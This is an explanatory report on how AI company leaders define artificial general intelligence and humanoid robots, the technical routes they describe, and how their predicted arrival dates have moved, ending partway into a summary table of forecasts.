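# Company leaders' timelines for artificial general intelligence and humanoid robots, and the evidence for them

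## What do "narrow AI", "AGI" and "humanoid robot" mean in these forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expect something like it within a few years, while people at OpenAI have suggested that it is more or less here. Makers of humanoid robots expect machines that can do general physical work to follow soon after. These speakers do not all use the terms in the same way, so nobody can check a forecast of "AGI by 2029", or compare it with another, without knowing what the forecaster would count as AGI.

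### Narrow and general

For most of the field's history, researchers built what is now called narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is a chess program that can beat any human player but do nothing else. A more recent example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists all over the world use it, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the contrasting term "artificial general intelligence" with a book in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

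METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition of AGI from writing on international security. It covered systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation. Most later definitions drop the comparison with the brain and describe what a system can do rather than how it works. In *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers argue that a definition need not require brain-like processes, because language models perform well without learning as humans do.

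Today's leading AI systems don't fit well into either "narrow AI" or "AGI". A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text, first to predict text and then to answer questions and solve problems. An agent is such a model with tools, such as a web browser, and a goal to pursue over many steps. These systems are plainly not narrow, since the same kind of model that answers a schoolchild's question can also do research mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, grants that chatbots are already general "to some degree".

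The systems are not "fully general" either. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies for such work. The systems are also "jagged", meaning that they are excellent at some things and poor at others that people find easy. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures AI against a well-educated adult in ten domains of intelligence, drawn from a psychological model of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with serious deficits in long-term memory. Both models are now old, but in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, a recorded conversation from spring 2026, Hassabis still listed some aspects of memory as unsolved, along with long-term reasoning and continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training ends).

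### The main definitions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei dislikes the term and instead lists the properties of what he calls "powerful AI". Hassabis gave a full version of his definition in an interview at Davos (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). The news site The Decoder reported that Legg uses a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence.

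People who run surveys and forecasting platforms have had to find other wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses the two milestones used in the largest surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. It also covers the "weak" and "strong" AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities for future events.

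| Term | What would count | Does it require physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the charter of OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not stated |
| Powerful AI, in Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; works alone for hours, days or weeks; runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | No. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer |
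| AGI, Hassabis in Kantrowitz | All human cognitive capabilities, including the highest creativity | Yes in this version, which adds "physical intelligence"; his shorter versions mention only cognition |
| Minimal AGI, Legg in The Decoder | The cognitive tasks that most people can typically do | No |
| HLMI, in surveys | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes, since "every task" includes manual ones |
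| Full automation of labour, in surveys | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes |
| Weak AGI, on Metaculus | One system passes a fixed list of tests | No |
| Strong AGI, on Metaculus | One system passes a harder list | Yes, the list includes a robotics threshold |

The right-hand column matters because a system that runs entirely in a data centre could meet Amodei's definition and still fall well short of HLMI, which also covers physical work such as lifting boxes. It is less clear whether OpenAI's definition requires physical work. Manual trades are economically valuable, but a system might be able to do "most" such work without them, depending on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages, which the charter doesn't specify.

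The definitions also differ in whom they compare the machine with. Legg's minimal AGI needs only the abilities of a typical person, while Amodei requires a system to outdo Nobel laureates in most fields. Legg's test is nevertheless stricter about weak points. A system would have to pass a broad suite of ordinary cognitive tasks, and then teams of people would have full access to it for months to look for weak points. It would qualify only if they found none. A system with uneven abilities might therefore meet Amodei's requirement but fail Legg's test because of a mistake no ordinary adult would make.

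The survey terms also need care. Sarma and colleagues give two definitions of HLMI, the "every task" version and an older one under which machines do most professions as well as a typical human. The older version is much easier to satisfy, and the recent large surveys do not use it. In a 2023 survey, the median dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because an occupation is made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap. But the organisers asked when machines *could* do every occupation, so the gap is probably due in large part to the framing of the question. On Metaculus, somebody must be able to verify the answer, so the platform reduces AGI to a list of concrete tests. That makes the target narrower and, Sarma and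 colleagues argue, probably makes the platform's dates earlier than those of surveys.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis sets the most demanding standard for AGI among the company leaders, because he measures a machine against the best that any human has done. He would want it to produce a new theory of physics, or a new genre of art. To test the scientific part, he has proposed an "Einstein test", in which researchers would train a model only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery.

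Reports give different cut-off years because Hassabis has described two versions of the experiment. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as choosing a 1911 cut-off, with the target being general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the same version. In the Y Combinator conversation, however, Hassabis named 1901 as the cut-off and Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, as the target. The transcript is automatic and could contain a misheard year, but a 1911 cut-off would make no sense with a 1905 target, so this must be a separate version. A model with the 1911 cut-off could learn special relativity from its training data and build on it, whereas a model with the 1901 cut-off would have to invent it.

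Several teams have tried such experiments. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article summarising reporting in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations available at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics with no sign of understanding it. Another team used a 1930 cut-off and found that its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, evidently because the training data included later material from misdated or badly digitised sources.

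These failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Too little text survives from before 1911 to train a model of the usual size, and a smaller model may fail because of its size, so the test is hard to run fairly.

The Riemann proof does not settle the matter on Hassabis's terms. In a Y Combinator conversation in the spring, he guessed that AI might be a couple of years away from such a result, which came in November. But he also said it would be harder to pose a new set of problems that leading mathematicians would think worth a lifetime's effort, and that AI lacked this ability.

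### One model, two verdicts

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and Hassabis could agree on every measurement of the model's abilities and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define AGI differently. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman did not formally declare that AGI had arrived, and he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept"; Siegler took the remark for marketing. Kanchwala reports that in October, weeks after the launch, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away, so Astra does not meet his definition.

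### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even when forecasters agree on a definition, "arrival" can refer to any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is its operational deployment in widely used products and workflows. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first event and economists the third. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

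The length of the gaps is disputed. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, but that a company might also hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons. The history of electricity shows that long lags can happen, but it is not a good basis for predicting how long these gaps will be.

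### How to read a forecast

A complete forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by each date. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2032 and 80 percent by the end of 2045, with the remaining 20 percent for later dates or never. Her median forecast is 2032, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. She might also sincerely say that AGI "could arrive by 2027", as might someone who put the chance of that at 2 percent or 70 percent. "Could" means only that the speaker does not rule out the date, so readers cannot infer the speaker's median forecast from it.

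Some of the leaders' best-known statements give a median date, and others don't. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but that it might take much longer, and many people would remember only the year. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more informative. In it he sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. This doesn't give a median, because "decent" might mean 25 percent or 50, but it suggests that his median was only a few years away. The Decoder reported that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, which is a median in the strict sense.

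A forecaster's median can also legitimately move later just because time passes without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the imaginary forecaster has learned nothing else. She must discard the 10 percent she had placed on the years up to then and rescale the other 90. Her new median falls where her original curve reaches 55 percent (the lost 10 plus half of 90). If the curve rises evenly between 2032 and 2045, that is around 2034, about two years later than her old median. A median that moves back a full year every year is harder to justify.

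In a survey, "median" usually means the middle answer, with half the respondents giving an earlier date and half a later one. It can look precise even when the individual answers are decades apart.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, and is meant to work in places built for people. The argument for this shape is that a robot with human proportions could use existing stairs, shelves, door handles and hand tools without costly rebuilding. A human shape doesn't make a robot generally capable. A humanoid that only carries plastic crates from one conveyor belt to another is as narrow as a chess program, and a wheeled machine with one arm might be less narrow. Robot makers forecast a machine that can take on most physical jobs with little new engineering for each, and this generality is the main claim that needs evidence.

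The evidence varies in strength. In a demonstration, the maker chooses the task and the setting, and often shows the best of several attempts. A person may also be controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). A good demonstration shows that the hardware can make the movements, but without further information it does not show how often the robot fails or how much of the time it was controlling itself.

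In a pilot, a few robots do real tasks in a customer's building for a limited time, usually with engineers close by. The failure rate begins to show at this stage. A robot that handles 98 percent of items correctly looks flawless in a two-minute film, but over a shift of 1,000 items it makes 20 mistakes that someone has to correct. A company can announce a pilot as a "deployment", though the customer may be paying little or nothing for it.

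Unsupervised paid work is a much stricter standard. The customer pays for the work because it is worth the price, the robot works shift after shift, and no employee stands by to rescue it or operates it remotely. In the terms that Sarma and colleagues use for AI, an honest demonstration is evidence of capability, and only regular paid work counts as deployment. A robot maker's sales figures therefore mean little unless we also know how many of its robots are working for paying customers and how often a person has to step in.

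## What route do company leaders describe from today's AI to AGI and robots?

Most company leaders describe a similar route to AGI. In it, chatbots learn to reason, reasoning systems become agents, agents begin to make discoveries, and some of those discoveries improve AI itself. The leaders disagree about whether existing methods are enough to reach AGI, and about where robots fit in this sequence.

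### The stages

The best-known list of stages is OpenAI's five levels of progress, which its leaders presented to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), using Bloomberg's wording, lists them as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, which can do an organisation's work. Quartz adds that a reasoner would match a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and that an agent would act for several days on a user's behalf. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second.

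The list describes results, but it doesn't include robots or explain what would move a system from one level to the next. OpenAI called it a work in progress, according to the 311 Institute. Some of the levels are also vague. "Aid in invention" is a low standard, and systems that help mathematicians solve open problems have surely met it. "The work of an organization" could mean the work of a two-person bookkeeping firm or of Toyota.

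Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, included robots in the sequence he laid out in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected agents that do real cognitive work, then systems that can "figure out novel insights", then possibly robots that can do tasks in the real world, with about a year between each. He was confident because he thought the hardest scientific insights had already come, in the work that led to GPT-4 and to o3, an early reasoning model. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger thezvi, called the sequence a bold prediction, except that Altman said only that the robots "may" arrive and used loose terms. Industrial robots have done tasks in the real world since the 1960s, so the last step is only interesting if Altman meant a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

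Amodei describes AI improving smoothly until it amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he asks readers to imagine as 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing at once. He thinks models are improving fairly evenly across all abilities, so their being better at some things than others "may not ultimately matter". A short commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that he doesn't mention robust generalisation, abstraction or world models (internal models of how the world works that a system can use to make predictions). Amodei could fairly answer that he was defining powerful AI by what it does, and that a system able to do those things would have whatever abilities they require. But that wouldn't settle whether present methods will produce those abilities.

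Hassabis suspects that current methods won't be enough. In the Davos interview that Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and suggested continual learning, better memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. When a chatbot looks something up on the web today, it can use what it found for the rest of the conversation, because the text sits in its context window (the material the model can consult while it answers). But the network itself doesn't change, so the next conversation starts without that information. Companies can save notes and feed them back in, and Google has begun to do so with users' personal data, but Hassabis wants the model itself to change over time. DeepMind's game-playing systems learned in this way, but only in games, and he did not know whether the technique would carry over to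 the real world.

He is nevertheless sure that today's large models will be a key component of AGI, though he is unsure whether they will be the only one. In spring 2026 he still thought "one or 2 things" might be missing, according to The AI Corner, but he could not imagine the current approach being a dead end.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the route as a series of uses for computing. In *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI* (Kinney, 2025), his account starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that its inventors trained on Nvidia's graphics chips. NVIDIA's (2025) summary of his keynote then lists "perception AI", which understands images and sounds, and "generative AI", which creates them. After that come agents and finally "physical AI", which can reason, plan and act in the world. AGI is not one of Huang's stages, so on his account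 a robot could become useful even if no one has built a machine that matches people at everything else.

Elon Musk's plan connects AGI and robots most directly. When he announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021, he argued that Tesla's cars were already robots on wheels, and that their cameras, chips and neural networks could go into a body with legs. His companies also make the chatbot Grok. Musk is therefore betting that progress in AI software will transfer quickly to a robot, and that a company good at mass-producing cars can mass-produce the robot.

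### Four drivers of progress

Behind these stages are four methods, and each makes the next more effective.

The oldest of these is the larger training run. A developer shows a network a passage of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"), and adjusts the network so that the correct token becomes more probable. The average error is called the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls predictably, roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the computation used in training. A tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Amodei makes the broader claim that with more computation and more training tasks, models improve at essentially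 every cognitive skill "we are able to measure". That doesn't cover skills nobody can measure well, such as the judgement to pick a research question worth ten years' work.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled DeepMind's first attempt to have a network learn the video game Pong from the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months the network lost every game 21–0, so it had no success to reinforce. Then it won a point, then several, then whole games.

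Language models start from a better position because, after training on text, a model might solve a hard mathematics problem once in fifty attempts, which is enough to learn from. Developers have the model make many attempts, check the answers automatically, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones. This works best where answers are easy to check. At a Davos discussion transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate partly for this reason. A chemist, by contrast, may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it.

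The third driver is using more computation to answer each question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer, and can correct a mistake, try another approach or make several separate attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 percent. But this only helps if the model can identify the successful attempt, so this method also works best in subjects with a reliable way to check answers. Huang said in 2025 that agents and reasoning needed "easily 100 times more" computation than Nvidia had expected a year earlier, as BizTech Magazine (2025) reported. That figure concerns demand for chips, and 100 times more computation need not make answers nearly 100 times better.

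Tools turn a reasoning model into an agent. The model issues a command, such as a web search or a request to run some code, reads the result, and chooses its next step. This cycle can continue for hours, and reliability then becomes the main difficulty. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99<sup>100</sup>), whereas at 99.9 percent its chance is 90 percent. A small improvement in the model can therefore let it finish much longer jobs. The calculation ignores that real agents can correct their own errors. In the Stanford conversation, Hassabis said that agents and tool use had become "genuinely useful" during 2026, but that it was still early.

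### The loop

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on a feedback loop. At Davos he said he expected companies to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to develop even better ones faster. He says the loop has already started, because AI writes much of Anthropic's code. In 2025, Altman similarly called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself.

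Amodei acknowledges that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as manufacturing chips and training models. Suppose a new model takes twelve months to develop, with six spent coding and designing experiments and six spent running the computers. If AI made the coding and design ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.6 months. Even if that work took no time at all, development would only double in speed. AI could get past this limit by discovering better algorithms, so that the same training run needs less computation. Altman hopes for this, and for new kinds of computing hardware.

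Hassabis is less sure that the loop will close without people. He can see it working in coding and mathematics, but he said that in messier subjects "you may need AGI itself" to close it. If he is right, the loop can't bring AI to general ability in those subjects, though it could still speed up progress afterwards. This is largely why he and Amodei give different dates. A later section covers the evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

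Any one of these links could fail while the others held.

| Link | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs keep producing broader ability | New models land on curves drawn in advance, and improve at skills nobody trained them for | The loss keeps falling while useful abilities stall |
| Reinforcement learning carries over to subjects without an automatic check | Training on mathematics and code also improves legal judgement or the design of experiments | Gains stay confined to subjects with a checker |
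| More computation gives better answers | Accuracy on new problems keeps rising with time spent, including where the model must judge its own work | Accuracy soon levels off, or the model elaborates on its first mistake |
| Agents can take over whole jobs | Agents finish weeks of untidy work without rescue | People still have to check every stage |
| Problem-solvers become inventors | Experts adopt a question or theory that a model came up with, or a model passes Hassabis's Einstein test | Models go on solving other people's problems and propose none of their own that experts value |
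| Present methods are enough | Larger versions of current models begin to retain what they learn on the job | That ability needs a new design, or does not come |
| AI speeds up AI development | The same gain in ability takes less time with the same chips and staff | AI writes nearly all the code, yet models improve no faster |

### Where robots fit in

In one account, AGI comes first and then solves robotics. Amodei notes that powerful AI, though it has no body, could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. Much of a robot engineer's work is cognitive, such as designing a hand or writing control software, so a datacentre full of geniuses might do decades of it in a few years. Altman goes further and imagines that people build the first million humanoids in the ordinary way, and that those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, to make more robots.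 The weak point of this account is testing. Hassabis warned at Davos that physical AI puts "hardware in the loop", which may limit how fast it improves, because finding out how quickly a robot hand wears out takes time, however intelligent its designer. The account would gain support if AI-designed robots began to beat those of human teams after very little physical testing, and lose support if AI came to outperform engineers at desk work while robots improved no faster than before.

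Huang and Musk instead assume that the method behind chatbots also works for robots, so the two can develop in parallel. A network that turns images and instructions into words can be adapted to turn them into movements, and more data and computation should then improve it. Huang has long promised a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics, and in January 2026 he called it "nearly here" (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*). However, ChatGPT's makers could draw on decades of text already on the internet, whereas no comparable record exists of the forces and joint angles people use to fold a shirt. The best evidence for Huang and Musk's view would be a robot model whose success rate rose predictably with training and which needed less and less new data for each additional task. If every new task still needed its own large set of demonstrations, the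 method would not have transferred.

Yann LeCun thinks that general intelligence depends on first learning how the physical world behaves, and that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, a company built around this idea. One of his arguments compares the data a child takes in through sight with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain some two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The training text is roughly the same size and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child understands that an unsupported cup will fall, and can learn to clear a table, without having read anything. LeCun concludes that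 text leaves out most of what people know about the world.

His alternative, set out in a 2022 paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is a system that learns a world model, largely by watching. It turns what it sees into an abstract summary, *s*, that leaves out unpredictable detail such as the movement of individual leaves. A second network predicts the next summary from the present one and a possible action, *a*:

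*s*<sub>next</sub> = *f*(*s*, *a*)

To plan, the system predicts where several sequences of actions would lead and picks the one whose outcome is closest to its goal. LeCun argues that a language model has no such step and just produces one token after another, with a chance of error each time. The reasoning models described above weaken his point about errors, since they can try several approaches and correct mistakes.

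Hassabis agrees with part of this. He regards world models as essential to AGI because long-term planning in the real world depends on them. He sees video generators as a step towards them, since a model that makes a realistic film of pouring water must have learned something about how liquids behave. But he said at Stanford that he was surprised a system could learn language from the internet "without having to act in the world". He suggested this was possible because language may contain more information about the world than linguists had assumed, and because human testers pass on a little of their understanding of the world whenever they approve or reject a model's answer.

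The success of language models is strong evidence against any claim that all advanced reasoning needs physical experience, since these systems can help solve open problems in mathematics without first learning to handle objects. LeCun's case is much stronger for everyday physical judgement, which is hard to learn from text. It would be stronger still if a model trained mostly on video could plan in unfamiliar rooms where language-based systems using far more computation failed. It would be very weak if language-based systems learned to do the same with only a little robot data.

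Which account is right also affects how to interpret a predicted date for robots. If capable robots depend on AGI to solve robotics, any delay to AGI also delays the robots. If the two develop in parallel, capable robots could arrive before AGI or long after it. If LeCun is right, companies that train mainly on text will miss their dates for both.

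## When do company leaders say AGI will arrive, and how have their dates moved?

As of late 2026, most company leaders who give dates expect AGI before 2030, and a few say it is already here. They usually count in years from the day they are speaking, so their forecasts are easier to compare as calendar dates. "Five to ten years", said in January 2026, means 2031 to 2036. A leader who repeats the phrase every January pushes his predicted date back by a year each time.

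### Hassabis, Legg and Pichai

Hassabis hardly moved his date for many years. He and Legg started DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which implied AGI in about 2030, and in February 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the project was on track. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said AGI was five to ten years away. A month later, at Google's developer conference, he guessed it would arrive just after 2030.

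*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave two figures for AGI in the same week at Davos in January 2026. He put the chance at 50 percent "within the decade" and also said it would take "five to 10 years". If "within the decade" means by the end of 2030, the two are hard to reconcile, because a range starting in 2031 leaves little room for an even chance before then. He also called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI.

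By October, Hassabis was saying "It's soon." He said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026.

Legg's date is much older than the others. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave roughly human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. The Decoder later reported that he still gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he raised the chance to over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure.

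Legg had to become much more optimistic to keep the same date for so long, even though his revision looks modest. His original figures put 40 percentage points on the years from 2018 to 2028, or about 4 a year. By the end of November 2026, roughly 46 points would be on dates that had already passed, leaving 54, of which only about 4 fall before 2028. If he had learned nothing after 2011 except that AGI had not arrived, his chance of AGI before 2028 would then be 4 in 54, or about 8 percent. The gap between that and his 65 percent measures how far events since 2011 have persuaded him, although some of it may come from a change of target, because minimal AGI could be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2011.

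Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is a little more cautious than either of them. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that AGI would probably come slightly after 2030, but that progress by 2030 would be dramatic whatever people called it.

### Amodei

Amodei's most quoted date for powerful AI, "as early as 2026", comes from his October 2024 essay. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, was one of many to repeat it without its caveat. At Davos in January 2025 Amodei was more definite, saying he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, according to a second-hand report in Kanchwala. That March, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, gives 2027 as Amodei's date for AI that beats people "in almost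 everything".

According to Kahn, Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two. He also expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years, but that forecast is about AI's effects, not its arrival. The research forecast comes closest to his definition of powerful AI and implies arrival by January 2028, which is consistent with the one to two years he gave in his January 2026 essay.

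### Musk

Musk usually talks about AI that is smarter than any human, a higher standard than Legg's. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in under five years. In May 2022 he gave a later date, writing on Twitter that he would be surprised not to have AGI by 2029.

Since then he has mostly predicted that it would arrive the same year or the next. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year", and in any case within two years. That December he wrote that this was increasingly likely by the end of 2025. In June 2025, at an event for start-up founders, he said it might happen that year and, if not, "next year for sure". At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

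Elon Musk rarely gives a probability, but in October 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5, his company's next model, would be AGI at 10 percent and rising. That is much less confident than the "for sure" he had said four months earlier, although the earlier forecast was about the whole field and this one was about a single model.

### Altman

In March 2024, Sam Altman said he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, or possibly somewhat sooner (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He went further in January 2025, writing in his essay *Reflections* that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and telling Bloomberg that it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But in the same interview, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" because some people would apply it to any of OpenAI's five levels. The Marketing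 AI Institute pointed out that it was odd to say this while claiming to know how to build AGI.

In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view". But in August, when CNBC asked whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). In September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. *Fortune* ran its story about that interview in September 2025 and again in June 2026, so readers could easily mistake the 2030 date for his latest view.

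In December 2025 Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reported, and complained that nobody had ever defined it. In July 2026 he called AGI "very close" and said GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to an article on a Chinese financial news site (龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). These statements conflict, so Altman was either using two definitions of AGI or had changed his mind about GPT-5.

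### The "AGI era"

In interviews with OpenAI's leaders for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, published in *TIME* on 26 August 2026 (Heath, 2026), Altman again dismissed the term AGI. But the company put itself 80 percent of the way to AGI, according to the introduction to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president told reporters that AGI had arrived.

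At a closed briefing, Greg Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" and, when discussing whether it could mark the arrival of AGI, said, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes a firmer version from the *Washington Post*, in which Brockman left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there." He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

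He qualified this by calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", in a report that Siegler quotes. He also said it had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, as he had once predicted, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Without that clause, OpenAI risks much less by using the word, so his statement is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would once have been.

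Press coverage that day disagreed about what Brockman was claiming. Franzen's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers *most* economically valuable work. Forlini recalled an older OpenAI definition that covers *all* such work, and Constantin used "generally smarter than humans". A system might meet one of these definitions but not the others. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, argues that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since the term appeared only in technical papers.

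Brockman's case rested largely on Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using ordinary software. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75. That is a real improvement, but at this level Astra would still leave a lot of ordinary computer work undone or do it wrongly.

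OpenAI's most dramatic figure for Astra was 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent. Franzen warns that OpenAI used its own harness, the software that manages a model's actions, to run Astra, while the comparison models may have had different ones. The harness can greatly affect scores. In August, Nvidia reported 100 percent on the test's public levels with a harness it designed.

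Neither test measures whether a system can do most economically valuable work, so these results could not confirm Brockman's statement under the charter definition. The statement was a personal judgement, and Australian specialists disputed it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Huang and Zuckerberg

In September 2026 press reports quoted Huang, too, as saying that AGI is here "now". In November 2023 he had told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that it would come within five years, if it meant a computer that could do about as well as people on tests. The newer claim is easy to defend under that definition, because leading models already match or beat people on many written tests.

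Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, prefers to talk about superintelligence and avoids naming a year. In July 2025 he wrote that it was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. On an investor call that October, he said other people's estimates ran from a few years to seven or more, and that Meta should build computing capacity early in case the short ones were right. Someone who thinks the short estimates are unlikely could still accept that reason for spending.

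### The record

| Speaker | When and where | What would arrive | By when | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | April 2025, *60 Minutes* | AGI | 2030–2035 | Range only |
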